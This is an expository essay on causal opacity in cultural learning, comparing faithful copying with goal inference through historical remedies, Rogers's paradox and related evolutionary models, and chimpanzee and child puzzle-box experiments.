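# Causal opacity and when faithful copying beats goal inference

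## Copying actions, inferring goals and hidden causes

Causal opacity is a learner's inability to tell, from what it sees and knows, which steps of a procedure produce the result and how. People, some animals and now machines learn skills by watching demonstrations, which show the steps but not the reasons for them. A learner who doesn't know the reasons can either copy every step or infer the procedure's goal and keep only the steps that seem to serve it, and the two approaches can go wrong in different ways.

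Bald's Leechbook, an Anglo-Saxon medical text some 1,100 years old, gives a remedy for a stye, an infection of the eyelash follicle. The maker pounds garlic with another plant of the onion family, adds wine and ox gall, leaves the mixture in a brass vessel for nine nights, wrings it through a cloth, stores it in a horn and puts it on the eye at night with a feather. Of two apprentices watching this, one might copy every step, including the horn and feather. The other might decide that the plants must be what cures the stye, and so use whatever bowl is at hand and strain the mixture after five days.

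In 2015 a team of chemists, biologists and historians made the salve as exactly as they could and found that it worked against MRSA, a bacterium known for resisting treatment. Kapitány, Kavanagh and colleagues (2018) recount in *Examining memory for ritualized gesture in complex causal sequences* that the salve worked better after standing for nine days than for five, and that the brass vessel made no difference. The selective apprentice was therefore right to drop the vessel but wrong to shorten the wait. More learning might not have helped, because brass has known antimicrobial properties and a chemist could well have kept the vessel and shortened the wait, getting both steps wrong. Ten years before the experiment, another group of scholars had discussed the same recipe and concluded that some Anglo-Saxon procedures turned good ingredients into useless mixtures.

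### What a learner can take from a demonstration

The apprentice who does everything is practising faithful copying, or imitation, which means reproducing the demonstrator's actions, including steps whose purpose the learner does not see. In goal emulation, the learner reproduces the demonstrator's result by means the learner chooses. Gergely (2010), in *Natural Pedagogy*, a lecture on how infants acquire culture, describes young chimpanzees learning to crack nuts by emulation. They see that the adult gets at the food, try one action after another from their own repertoire, and take several years to master the skill. Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues (2009), in *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, question the simple division between apes as emulators and children as imitators, but they also use "emulation" to mean learning only about the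 results of what others do.

In goal inference, the learner works out what the demonstrator is trying to achieve and plans for it directly. If the demonstrator fumbles, an emulator reproduces what happened, while a learner who has inferred the goal tries to achieve what the demonstrator intended. The inference usually relies on an assumption of rationality, which *Beyond rational imitation* takes from the computer scientist Allen Newell: an agent will choose an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Under this assumption, a demonstrator who does something roundabout should have a reason for it.

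Infants seem to reason a little like this. In a 2002 experiment, 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light box by touching it with her head. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own heads, compared with 21% when her hands were visibly occupied. On the usual reading, the infants in the second group understood that she used her head because her hands were busy, and their own hands were free, so they had no need to do the same. Gergely adds two details that make it less clear that the infants were copying. Every infant also touched the box with a hand at least once, and only about a tenth of the head touches counted as imitation matched the woman's movement. In the rest, the infants used a cheek, nose or ear.

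Fidelity is the share of a demonstrated procedure that survives one act of transmission, and any measure of it depends on how finely the observer divides the procedure. Infants who copy a demonstration by touching a box with their heads, but move differently from the demonstrator, show high fidelity if the observer records the procedure as "touch the box with your head" and very little if the observer records the movement itself.

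It also matters what the learner sees. Process information comes from watching how something is made, and product information comes from the finished thing alone. Somebody who owns a horn of the finished salve can smell the garlic in it but can't see that it stood for nine nights. Instead of copying, a learner can find things out by its own trial or reasoning, which is called individual learning. Engineers who train machines from demonstrations face much the same choice between having the machine copy actions and having it estimate the reward behind them.

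Learners can make two errors: over-imitation, which is copying steps that in fact do nothing for the result, and wrongful omission, which is dropping a step that the result depended on. *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines over-imitation more strictly, requiring that the learner could also have perceived that the step was unnecessary. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who, after watching a demonstration, twisted a pin 161 times even though it did nothing.

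### Four sources of opacity

Causal opacity concerns the link between action and outcome. An observer may also be unable to tell what the actor wants, which Kapitány and colleagues treat separately as "goal demotion". The stye remedy, for example, has a plain goal but several opaque steps.

Opacity is also a matter of degree. *Cultural transmission, reinvention, and progress*, an essay on a book by the cultural evolution researcher Alberto Acerbi, points out that the claim "most technology is opaque" is trivially true in one sense, because nobody understands the full causality behind any event. In another sense it is plainly false, because people who saw no link between a switch and a bulb would never think to use the switch. What matters is how much a given learner knows about a given step. The learner may know too little for at least four reasons.

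A wall, a casing or a layer of skin can hide a mechanism's moving parts from the learner. In many of the box experiments with children and apes, a demonstrator pokes a tool into a closed box and a reward comes out. Hoehl and colleagues consider it rational to copy every deliberate action on such a box, because the learner is finding out what the object does. They decline to call this over-imitation, even when one of the pokes has no effect.

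A learner can see a mechanism without understanding it. Researchers often replace the closed box with a clear one and assume that this makes the useless steps obvious. It may not, because a learner who sees that a stick touches nothing can conclude that it is useless only if they already believe it must touch the reward, or some part connected to it, to have any effect. Hoehl and colleagues give the example of a bolt on the outside of a transparent container. An adult would think that removing the bolt cannot affect the reward inside, but a child who has grown up with remote controls has seen many devices that act at a distance and might reasonably suspect that the bolt is another.

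In *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?*, Huber, Popovová and colleagues (2018) argue that a chimpanzee with some technical skill may grasp that stabbing the upper half of a box cannot release food from the lower half when a platform divides them. It is less clear how a dog watching from a metre away could know that a protruding lever is not connected to the door. In an earlier study that they discuss, three quarters of the dogs copied both the useless lever action and the useful one on their first trial, and about half were still working the lever after four trials. This could be over-imitation or a sensible guess about levers, depending on what the dogs understood, which we cannot infer from the transparency of the box.

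Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tried to avoid the difficulty by using objects with almost no mechanism: simple clear boxes, building blocks and a paper fan. They showed 94 children aged five to eight a sequence that included one pointless gesture, such as tapping the lid twice, and asked them to get the toy out as quickly as they could. Many children copied the gesture anyway, even when they later rated it as silly. So a child can copy a useless step while believing that it works, not knowing whether it works, or knowing that it does not. Causal opacity can explain the first two cases, but the third needs another explanation, probably a social one.

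**The effect is delayed or rare.** A process can be opaque even when every part of it is visible. *The Agential View of Misfortune* describes this problem in medicine, where many patients recover under a useless treatment and some die under the right one. Unless the effects are extreme and immediate, it takes controlled experiments, large samples and careful records to tell which treatments work. Or suppose a step prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in a hundred runs. A learner who drops the step has about an 82% chance of getting through the next twenty runs without an accident, and will probably conclude that the step was superstition.

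**The effect shows only in combination with other steps.** The wine in the stye remedy may fight bacteria itself, or it may only dissolve something else that does. If it is only a solvent, someone who tested the wine alone would see no effect and remove an ingredient that the mixture needs. Removing steps one at a time can also mislead when one step backs up another. If either of two precautions is enough, a learner can drop one without harm, then drop the other because nothing went wrong, and be left with neither. Testing steps one at a time cannot rule out such cases, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A ten-step procedure has 1,024 versions if each step can be kept or left out.

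### The ham and the nine nights

The standard example of copying an unnecessary step comes from *Sylvia's recipe*, by the developmental psychologists Gergely and Csibra (2006). In the story, which Gergely presents as true, Sylvia cuts a section off both ends of a ham before roasting it. Her visiting mother asks why, and Sylvia knows only that her mother always began that way. Her mother explains that she never had a pan wide enough for the whole ham.

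Sylvia had seen the whole procedure many times, but she did not know that her mother's pan was small, which was the only reason for the trimming. The step was necessary for her mother but useless in a kitchen with a bigger pan, so whether a step is needed has to be judged by the learner's circumstances, which may differ from the demonstrator's.

Reasons are easily lost like this. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* proposes that teachers tend to pass on directives without explanations, so that after repeated rounds of teaching only the directive survives. Its example is the handshake. If the gesture began as a way of showing an empty hand, people now know only that it is the right thing to do. Losing the reason makes an outdated food taboo easier to give up, but it also makes it easier to dismantle a procedural convention that still protects an institution.

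A changing environment can lead teachers to pass on aims as well as actions. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* describes a fishing game in which chains of players left messages for their successors. In a stable environment, the messages were mostly about which bait to use. When the environment kept changing, the chains came to leave messages about which fish to aim for, although many players still recommended bait too.

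The effect of cutting short the nine-night wait is harder to judge than the effect of not trimming the ham. If Sylvia stops trimming, she finds out the same evening that she has lost nothing and has more ham. An apprentice who strains the salve on the fifth day still has a salve made from the right ingredients, so he learns nothing that evening. Any harm would appear weeks later in a patient's eye. He may never connect it with the missing four nights, because some patients would have recovered anyway and others would not have recovered even with the best salve. Anthropologists more often cite the processing of bitter manioc, a root crop that can poison people slowly.

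### Two ways to be wrong

Keeping or dropping a step, when the step is needed or is not, gives four outcomes:

| | The result depends on the step | The step does nothing for the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner keeps the step** | Correct: the salve stands for nine nights | Over-imitation: Sylvia trims a ham that would fit her pan |
| **Learner drops the step** | Wrongful omission: the apprentice strains the salve on day five | Correct: Sylvia roasts the ham whole |

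A learner who copies everything never omits a necessary step (bottom left cell) but also copies unnecessary ones (top right). Leaving out steps that seem pointless reduces unnecessary copying but risks omitting something necessary. Which policy is better depends on how often puzzling steps turn out to matter and how serious each mistake is.

Over-imitation often wastes only a little time or food, but useless practices can also be expensive and persist. People have spent a great deal on bloodletting and divination, for example. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 480 participants. In chains of four generations, players fed nine virtual plants with nutrients of three colours and prices, saw scores that included random noise, and left advice for the next generation. When the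 plants were all grey, scores rose from one generation to the next. When the plants had colours, many players matched nutrient to flower, at about five times the cost of the best solution, and the chains showed no statistically significant improvement. Matching colours was appealing enough to stop people looking for something better. Faithful copying played a smaller part, since fewer than one player in five began by using the inherited solution exactly.

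The errors also differ in how easily a learner can correct them. Some psychologists explain children's blanket copying as a strategy that *Social Learning in the Real-World* calls "copy-all, refine later", in which children copy the whole sequence and drop the unnecessary steps as they gain experience. A learner can always drop a copied step later, but may need to find the demonstrator again to recover one they left out. The strategy works well for hams, but it is less safe where effects are late or rare, because experience will then lead learners to drop some necessary steps too.

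Most of the famous experiments test only the cases in the right-hand column of the table. According to Hoehl and colleagues, the many over-imitation tasks all have a model perform both relevant and irrelevant actions on an object before the participant gets a turn. The irrelevant action is the puzzling one, and the experimenter has made sure that it does nothing, so copying it counts as over-imitation and omitting it counts as efficient. A child could also omit the relevant action, but its purpose is typically plain, such as opening the door in front of the reward. Such a task can show how often children keep a useless step, and under what social pressure, but not what they would have lost by dropping puzzling steps if some of those steps had mattered, because the design excludes that case.

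## Models of when copying beats working it out alone

The simplest case is a single step that the learner does not understand. Suppose the step matters with probability p, and the learner loses L by skipping it when it matters and c by performing it. Skipping the step loses pL on average, so the learner should perform it whenever pL is greater than c. Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.05, L = 100 and c = 1. The learner then loses 5 on average by skipping the step and 1 by performing it, so the learner should perform it even though it is 95% likely to be useless.

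With these values the threshold is p = 0.01, so the learner would have to be more than 99% sure that the step does nothing before dropping it. Causal opacity makes p hard to know. A learner who can think of no way for a step to work may set p close to zero, but that mostly reflects how much the learner knows. An apprentice who has never heard of bacteria can't think of a reason to leave a salve standing for nine nights, but that is weak evidence that there isn't one. The rule can also err the other way, because a learner who imagines a large enough disaster can justify any step, including bloodletting if people believe that the patient may otherwise die. If L is a million, a one in a hundred thousand chance that the step matters is enough.

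Applying the rule to one step at a time can also give the wrong answer when there are many costly steps. Suppose a procedure has 30 puzzling steps, each with an independent 5% chance of mattering and a cost of 4. Each step passes the test, because dropping it alone creates an expected loss of 5, which is more than the cost of keeping it. But keeping all 30 costs 120, more than the loss of 100 they protect against, while dropping all 30 costs about 79 on average, because the result can only be ruined once. A learner who tries dropping just one step will not discover this, since that raises the expected cost from 120 to 121.

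The rule also assumes that the demonstrator's procedure still works. If conditions have changed since somebody worked it out, the learner may be copying a solution to a problem that no longer exists, as Sylvia did with her ham. So it matters where the demonstrator got the procedure, and many demonstrators will have copied it too.

### Rogers's paradox

The anthropologist Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, studied this problem with an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Its environment has two possible states, and a different behaviour suits each. The right behaviour brings a benefit, which we set at 1, and the wrong one does the same amount of harm. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability u, after which it is equally likely to be in either state. Some snerdwumps learn individually and always find the right behaviour, but doing so uses up a fraction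 c of the benefit (c now stands for this fraction), leaving them with 1 − c. The others copy a random member of the previous generation. Rogers allows for copying to use up some of the benefit too, but the argument is easier to follow if we assume it uses none.

Let x be the share of copiers, and let q be the chance that a copier's information is current, meaning that nothing has disturbed the environment since somebody last learned the behaviour directly. Two things must be true for this. The environment must have stayed undisturbed since the previous generation, which has probability 1 − u, and the individual whom the copier watched must have had current information. That individual was an individual learner with probability 1 − x, and then certainly had it, or another copier with probability x, and then had it with probability q. So

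q = (1 − u) × [(1 − x) + xq]

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − x) / (1 − (1 − u)x).

Rogers reaches the same formula by summing over copying chains of every possible length. Out-of-date information is worth nothing on average because the old behaviour is still right half the time, so the gains cancel the losses. A copier's average payoff is therefore q.

To illustrate, let u = 0.1 and c = 0.2:

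| Share of copiers | Copier's average payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One third | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The first copiers do well because nearly everyone they copy has just studied the environment. As copying spreads, more copiers learn from other copiers, and their information gets older. Natural selection increases the share of copiers until their payoff falls to that of individual learners, which happens when q = 1 − c. Here, that means 56% of the population are copiers. Their behaviour is then right 90% of the time (80% because their information is current and another 10% by luck), and what they save by not learning individually makes up for their mistakes. The average payoff is 0.80, the same as before anyone copied.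 The population would do slightly better with about a third of its members copying, but selection would not keep it there, because copiers would still have a higher payoff than individual learners.

This result is now called Rogers's paradox, because most people assume that culture makes a species better off. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) compare this kind of copying to cheating on a test. The cheat avoids studying and does as well as the person they copy from, but adds nothing to what anybody knows.

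The paradox remains even when a problem is very hard to solve alone. If learning alone uses up 80% of the benefit and a disturbance comes only once in a hundred generations, the formula gives a population in which more than 99% are copiers, but the average payoff is 0.2, the same as if everyone learned alone. The difficulty of learning alone therefore explains why copying is common, but not why it is useful, which needs a separate explanation.

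Rogers concluded that if human culture is useful, the reason must be something he had left out of his model, and he listed four candidates. In the model, copiers don't favour successful individuals or useful behaviour, and they don't improve what they copy. Nor does anyone choose between copying and learning alone according to the quality of the evidence. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* reproduces the paradox with agents who choose among options whose payoffs keep changing, so it is not limited to snerdwumps. But those agents too were fixed as pure copiers or pure individual learners. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* treats the paradox as an example of what happens when modellers oversimplify their agents. That seems fair, but the simplification was useful, because most later models work by adding one of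 the things on Rogers's list.

### Choosing when to copy

Real learners can switch between copying and working things out, and they have reason to, because the evidence available to them varies. Boyd and colleagues give the example of a hunter who happens to see a wounded polar bear and can connect it with a particular track. That hunter learns easily and accurately what the track means, which hunters who see only the track would find much harder to work out.

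In the models Boyd and colleagues describe, each individual inherits a threshold for the quality of evidence, acts on evidence from the environment that is better than the threshold, and otherwise copies. As an invented example, suppose that a learner working alone is right 90% of the time in clear situations and 60% of the time in murky ones, and that each kind makes up half of all situations. If copying is right 80% of the time, a learner who always works alone is right in 75% of cases, one who always copies in 80%, and one who copies only in murky situations in 85%. The example fixes the accuracy of copying, but in the models it depends on what everyone else does. Boyd and colleagues report that selection then settles on a mixture of copying and learning alone, with a higher average payoff than in a population without copying. This avoids Rogers's result because individuals can copy when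 the evidence is poor, so the learning they do alone is better.

The threshold depends on how hard the problem is. When most individuals can solve it from what they see around them, copying plays a modest part. When few can, selection favours a high threshold, and most individuals copy even if their own evidence points to a different behaviour. This is the best general argument for keeping a step that looks pointless, because that impression is also a kind of evidence, and it is poor evidence when the procedure is opaque. The argument requires a fairly stable environment. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) similarly summarise their earlier models as showing that selection favours leaving copied behaviour unmodified when learning alone is costly or error-prone and the environment varies, but not too much.

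Charles Perreault, Cristina Moya and Robert Boyd (2012), in *A Bayesian approach to the evolution of social learning*, model learners who combine other people's behaviour with their own evidence instead of choosing between copying and learning alone. The learners do this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. Selection in this model favours giving heavy weight to other people's behaviour when the environment changes slowly or when other cues predict it badly. Experimenters have since tested this prediction on people who are unsure what to do. Selection in the model also favours leaning towards whatever the majority does.

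Suppose a learner thinks a puzzling step is useless, and such impressions are right 60% of the time. Three experienced people all perform the step, and each is right 70% of the time about whether a step is useful. Starting from even odds, the learner should put the probability that the step is useful at 89%. That figure assumes the three formed their opinions independently. If two of them copied the third, all three count as one opinion, and the probability falls to 61%. The learner usually can't tell which case applies. Either figure is still a better estimate of p for the keep-or-drop rule than one based only on looking at the step, because it includes the evidence that competent people perform it.

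Most of these models count both copying actions and inferring what lies behind them as social learning, so they offer little guidance on which a learner should do. One exception is *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, which compares simulated agents who learn from others' beliefs with agents who learn from others' policies, their rules for acting. In some combinations of limited capacity and complex environments, agents who learned from beliefs did worse than agents who didn't learn from others at all. Learning from policies did harm in fewer cases, and the harm was slight. The result covers only one family of simulated agents, but it fits the idea that inference requires more of a learner than copying does.

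### Copying the successful

A learner can also do well by choosing whom to copy. In an example from Boyd and colleagues, a learner notices that an uncle's bow shoots farther. It is thicker and less tapered, and the sinew is attached with a different plait. The learner copies all three features, although only the plait matters. If enough people do this, the better plait spreads without anyone knowing why it works. People who combine features from different successful makers can also end up with a bow better than any in the previous generation. Experimenters have looked for this kind of improvement in chains of people adjusting a wheel they did not understand.

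Boyd and colleagues say that copying irrelevant features only adds noise to this process. This assumes that c in the keep-or-drop rule is small, which is reasonable for the thickness of a bow but not for every custom of successful people. A successful person's useless habits spread along with the useful ones, and comparing makers gives nobody a reason to drop them.

In 2010 Luke Rendell, Kevin Laland and their colleagues published *Why Copy Others?*, the results of a computer tournament with 104 entries. Each entry was a set of rules for when simulated agents should try something new, observe others or use a behaviour they already knew, in a world of 100 possible behaviours whose payoffs changed over time. The winning entry relied almost entirely on observing others and gave older information less weight. Copying did so well because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. Anyone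 who watched them therefore saw a selection of good behaviours, while an agent who tried something new got a behaviour at random.

This helps to explain why skilled performers are worth copying, since they have already discarded most of what doesn't work. But each behaviour in the tournament was a single act with a payoff. An agent could copy the wrong act, but it could not leave out one step of a procedure or copy a useless step along with the useful ones. The tournament therefore supports relying on other people's procedures but does not show how much of each procedure to keep.

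### Copying first and checking afterwards

The simplest reply to Rogers's paradox is to let copiers notice when copying has failed them. *Rogers' paradox*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that most animals that can learn alone can also learn from others, so it makes little sense to model individual and social learners as two fixed types. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) added a third type to Rogers's model, the critical social learner, which copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Their model also allows for failed individual learning and inaccurate copying.

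In the model, critical learners always do better than pure copiers and typically do better than pure individual learners. Critical learning is also evolutionarily stable (once everybody uses it, no rare alternative can spread) unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment varies a great deal, or copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than learning alone.

Suppose, with the numbers from the table above, that everyone is a critical learner and can always tell, without losing any payoff, when a copied behaviour has failed. A disturbance comes in one generation out of ten, and half of disturbances leave the environment unchanged, so copied behaviour fails in only 5% of generations. Learners lose the 0.2 for learning alone only in those generations, so the average payoff is 0.99 instead of 0.80.

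But the learner has to notice the failure. If learners miss some failures, and keep and pass on those faulty copies, the advantage shrinks quickly. In the same example, the average payoff falls to 0.90 when learners notice half of all failures. When they notice only three in ten, it is 0.80, and the population would do just as well without copying. When they notice one in ten, it is 0.52, because each generation copies the errors that the previous one missed, and the errors accumulate.

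Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers’ Paradox Recast and Resolved*, explicitly assume that learners can know that a behaviour doesn't fit the environment without knowing what would fit. Causal opacity does not always prevent this. A child who has no idea how a puzzle box works can still see whether the reward has come out, and a critical learner needs to see only the result. Judging a behaviour this way is harder when the result is late, rare or difficult to measure. *The evolution of social learning*, an online tutorial, gives the example of eating the same wild mushrooms as a neighbour, assuming that the neighbour isn't sick or dead. Checking the neighbour's health works well if the mushroom kills overnight, but poorly if it damages the liver over ten years.

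Even a reliable check tests only the procedure as a whole. A critical learner who copies a procedure that works keeps all of it, including every useless step. If the procedure fails, the learner can't tell from the check which step was at fault, and starts again alone. Critical learning, as Enquist and colleagues define it, therefore protects a population against outdated procedures but not against over-imitation.

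Rendell and colleagues simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, who could copy only their neighbours in some runs and anyone in the population in others. They compared critical learning with pure copying, pure individual learning and conditional social learning, in which individuals try to learn alone and copy only if that fails. Both strategies that mix copying with individual learning could resolve the paradox, but under some conditions pure copying beat them. When individuals lived near their parents and copied their neighbours, pure copying could spread even while it lowered the average payoff below that of a population of individual learners.

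Two details of this simulation bear on opaque procedures. First, a behaviour one step away from the best still earns part of the full payoff, from 91% in the mildest environment to 20% in the harshest. The simulated learners recognise the mistake in both cases, but a real learner would have trouble noticing a 9% shortfall. Second, a critical learner who rejects a copied behaviour, then tries to learn alone and fails, cannot go back to the copied behaviour, even if the outcome is worse. A learner who drops a step from a demonstration that it cannot watch again is in a similar position.

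Checking a copied behaviour can also lead learners to reject a good one. Arbilly, Motro and colleagues simulated foragers in an environment where the richest food sources paid off least often. Foragers who relied on their own experience tended to avoid these sources because most visits failed, and selection strongly favoured using information from others. If a source pays off on one visit in ten, a forager who tries it five times has a 59% chance of finding nothing. A critical learner who found nothing would conclude that the copied behaviour had failed and give it up.

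### How much survives each transmission

All of this assumes that the procedure reaches the learner intact. Small differences in copying fidelity grow along a chain of transmissions. Suppose a procedure has ten necessary steps, each with a 95% chance of surviving a single transmission. All ten survive one transmission 60% of the time, and five in a row 8% of the time. If each step has a 99% chance, the figures are 90% and 61%. These figures are only illustrations, and they assume that steps are lost independently and never restored.

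How much repeated viewing helps also depends on why learners lose steps. Suppose each learner has a 5% chance of missing a given step through inattention on each viewing, and watches the demonstration three times. A step is then lost only if the learner misses it all three times, and the complete procedure survives more than 99% of transmissions. Watching again helps much less if the learner saw the step but left it out because it looked pointless, since it will probably look pointless on later viewings and to the next learner.

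*High-Fidelity Social Learning via Shared Episodic Memories Enhances Collaborative Foraging* (Freire and Verschure, 2024) simulates four agents that gather fruit on a small grid and can pass one another complete sequences of remembered actions that led to a reward. With perfect transmission, sharing improved their results, and more frequent sharing improved them more. When each element of a sequence had a 10% chance of being lost, the sharing agents did no better than agents that learned alone. At that rate, a sequence of twenty elements would arrive complete only about 12% of the time.

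Over many generations, fidelity also determines whether improvements can accumulate. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland (2012) modelled a group that could invent, modify, combine or lose cultural traits. Small increases in fidelity were enough to start a build-up of increasingly complex traits. Combining and modifying traits had less influence, and the rate of new inventions hardly mattered. This may be because a group that loses its best techniques in every generation keeps reinventing the same simple ones. Boyd similarly says in Joseph Noel Walker's interview *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals* that in many models, when learners make too many errors, small bubbles of technology appear, last for a while and disappear.

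Few species copy accurately, which is puzzling if accurate copying is so valuable. Boyd and Richerson suggest that the capacity is hard to evolve while it is rare. They modelled a skill that individuals sometimes discover alone, and a capacity for learning it by observation that carries a fitness penalty. When observers are rare, they can copy only what individual learners have discovered, but when observers are common, the skill builds up in the population and there is nearly always something worth copying.

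When a skill is hard to discover, the capacity to learn it by observation can persist in Boyd and Richerson's model even where it could not first spread. Suppose an individual has a 5% chance of finding the skill alone, the environment changes once in a hundred generations, each observer watches one other individual, and copying lowers fitness as much as learning alone does. The first observers gain only if having the capacity lowers fitness by less than about 5% of the skill's value. Once everyone has the capacity, it can survive even if it lowers fitness by up to 79% of that value. Boyd and Richerson think it may have first evolved for another purpose, such as understanding what other members of the group want. The model assumes that an observer who sees a skilled individual acquires the skill, so it doesn't cover observers who watch an expert but leave out a necessary step.

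Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, looked for the conditions under which the benefits of accurate copying would outweigh its penalties from the beginning. In their model, a skill consists of several quantities to get right, such as a spear's length, diameter and balance point. Everyone begins with an intuition about each quantity. Individual learners improve on their intuitions by trial and incur a penalty for every trial. Low-fidelity social learners watch how other people's efforts turn out, estimate what those people were aiming for, and combine that estimate with their own intuition. High-fidelity learners copy another individual's estimates directly and incur a fixed penalty per quantity.

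In the settings that Montrey and Shultz plot, each quantity runs from 0 to 1 and the starting intuition is wrong by 0.5. An individual learner makes about 23 trials, at a total cost of 0.11, and ends up 0.17 away from the ideal. A high-fidelity learner gets the same accuracy at once and gains if copying costs less than 0.11. A low-fidelity learner loses some accuracy because its own intuition pulls the estimate back, and it gains only if watching somebody else costs less than about a fifth as much as a trial of its own.

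High-fidelity learning is most likely to evolve when copying and individual learning both carry small fitness penalties, individuals learn a lot on their own, behaviour is flexible, and skills are complex and hard to guess. Complexity matters because the capacity for high-fidelity learning carries a fixed penalty, from extra brain tissue for example. The benefit of learning a skill with two parts may never outweigh that penalty, but the benefit of learning one with thirty parts can. Low-fidelity learning can evolve when skills are simple, and it does best when individual learning is infrequent and carries a large penalty. This might explain why many species learn from one another but few build on what they learn.

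Several of the assumptions favour accurate copying. High-fidelity learners make virtually no errors, and the best values never change, so what they learn doesn't go out of date, as it does in Rogers's model. Montrey and Shultz also assume that each skill has one best version and that its parts are independent, although they acknowledge that in making stone tools the right value for one part can depend on another. An opaque recipe whose ingredients work only together would be harder to learn by trial than anything in their model, and a partial copy of it might be worthless. They define accurate copying by how well the skill survives, so it could involve imitation, gesture or language.

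Montrey and Shultz mention cultural attraction theory as an alternative to the emphasis on fidelity. Its supporters argue that learners often reconstruct a behaviour from incomplete evidence, and that traditions can last because different people tend to reconstruct them in the same way. For example, someone who hears a familiar proverb with a word missing can usually supply the word. Scott-Phillips (2022) also doubts that natural selection gave humans special capacities for imitation, and puts more weight on the flexible, open-ended nature of human communication.

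Learners can make up for much of what inexact copying loses by reconstructing missing steps. In the ten-step example, if they restore half of the steps that would otherwise be lost, the chance of a complete procedure rises from 60% to 78% after one transmission and from 8% to 28% after five. But they can only restore a step if they have some sign that it is missing. A learner who forgets to open the door in front of a reward will soon work out what went wrong, whereas one who forgets to leave the salve standing cannot work out that it should have stood for nine nights. Learners may also agree on the wrong reconstruction, much as many players in Saral and colleagues' plant experiment settled on matching nutrients to flowers by colour. A teacher can sometimes protect an opaque step by putting it into words, since "nine nights" is easy to remember and pass on even if nobody knows what the nights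 are for.

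## Puzzle-box experiments with opaque and transparent boxes

If copying is useful when a learner's own evidence is poor, learners should copy more of a demonstration when they can't see what each action does. Horner and Whiten (2005) tested this in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. They showed young chimpanzees, and then children, the same demonstration on two boxes that differed only in whether the learner could see inside.

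The two boxes had the same structure, but one was clear and the other opaque. Each had a hole in the top, covered by a sliding bolt, and a hole in the front, covered by a small door. The front hole opened into a sloping tube with food at the bottom. A barrier beneath the top hole stopped a rod pushed in there from reaching the tube. A human demonstrator first hit the bolt with the rod, moved it aside and poked the rod into the top hole against the barrier, none of which helped to get the food. Then the demonstrator opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the food.

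Horner and Whiten hid the food even in the clear box. They painted the tube black and wrapped the food in black plastic so that an animal could not skip the actions on top of the box simply because it saw food elsewhere. It could still see that the rod hit the barrier and touched nothing else.

### The chimpanzees

Twelve wild-born chimpanzees aged two to six took part at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Each sat beside the demonstrator or on the demonstrator's lap, watched three demonstrations and then had up to five minutes with the box. It then had two more turns, each after one further demonstration. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, it repeated the procedure with the other box. Six began with the opaque box and six with the clear one.

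Horner and Whiten counted how often each learner put the rod into either hole, and calculated the share of these insertions that went into the useless hole at the top. An animal that poked the top three times and the front once would score 75%. The medians for the chimpanzees, and for the children who later did the same task, were:

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| **Chimpanzees, opaque box first** | 59% | 6% |
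| **Chimpanzees, clear box first** | 8% | 0% |
| **Children, opaque box first** | 71% | 80% |
| **Children, clear box first** | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees who began with the opaque box often used the top hole, then almost stopped using it when they could see inside. All six must have changed in this direction, because the test statistic Horner and Whiten report is the largest that six animals can produce. The chimpanzees who began with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole from their first turn, so practice does not explain the change.

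The results from the chimpanzees that began with the clear box are harder to interpret. Their use of the top hole rose only to 8% with the opaque box, an increase that was not statistically significant. Horner and Whiten suggest that these chimpanzees applied what they had learned from the clear box to the opaque one. That would fit the idea that opacity depends on what the learner knows as well as on the object. But only three of the six changed, and the test cannot give a significant result with three animals, however large the change. So the chimpanzees may have carried over everything they had learned, or only some of it.

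The effect of opacity therefore rests on six animals, and no group tried the box without a demonstration. A chimpanzee with a rod might well poke it into a dark hole to find out what is there, and have less reason to do so when it can see a barrier. Some of the 59% may have been such exploration.

The clear box can help only a chimpanzee that knows a tool must touch something to move it, and that a clear barrier prevents this. Horner and Whiten tested the same animals for both kinds of knowledge. A week after the main experiment, they offered each chimpanzee a choice of two rakes, only one of which would touch the food when pulled. The median score was 80% over ten choices, where guessing would give 50%. A week later, the chimpanzees chose between rakes in front of two boxes, with a clear panel blocking the way to one of the two pieces of banana. The median was 75% over eight choices. As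 a group, the chimpanzees knew enough to see that the top hole was useless. This makes it more plausible that they used that knowledge at the puzzle box, though the tests cannot show that they did.

### Places or actions

In *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010) object that the chimpanzees may not have imitated anything. Chimpanzees put sticks into holes without being shown how, so they could have learned from the demonstration only where to use the rod and come up with the action themselves. On this reading, they could see through the clear box that one of the two places was not worth trying.

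In Horner and Whiten's experiment, the demonstrator opened the door by lifting it for half the chimpanzees and by sliding it for the other half. Chimpanzees that had seen it lifted used lifting for a median of 96% of their openings, compared with 33% among those that had seen it slid. Both groups opened the same door in the same place, so location alone does not explain the difference. An independent coder who watched six of the animals also correctly identified which method each had seen.

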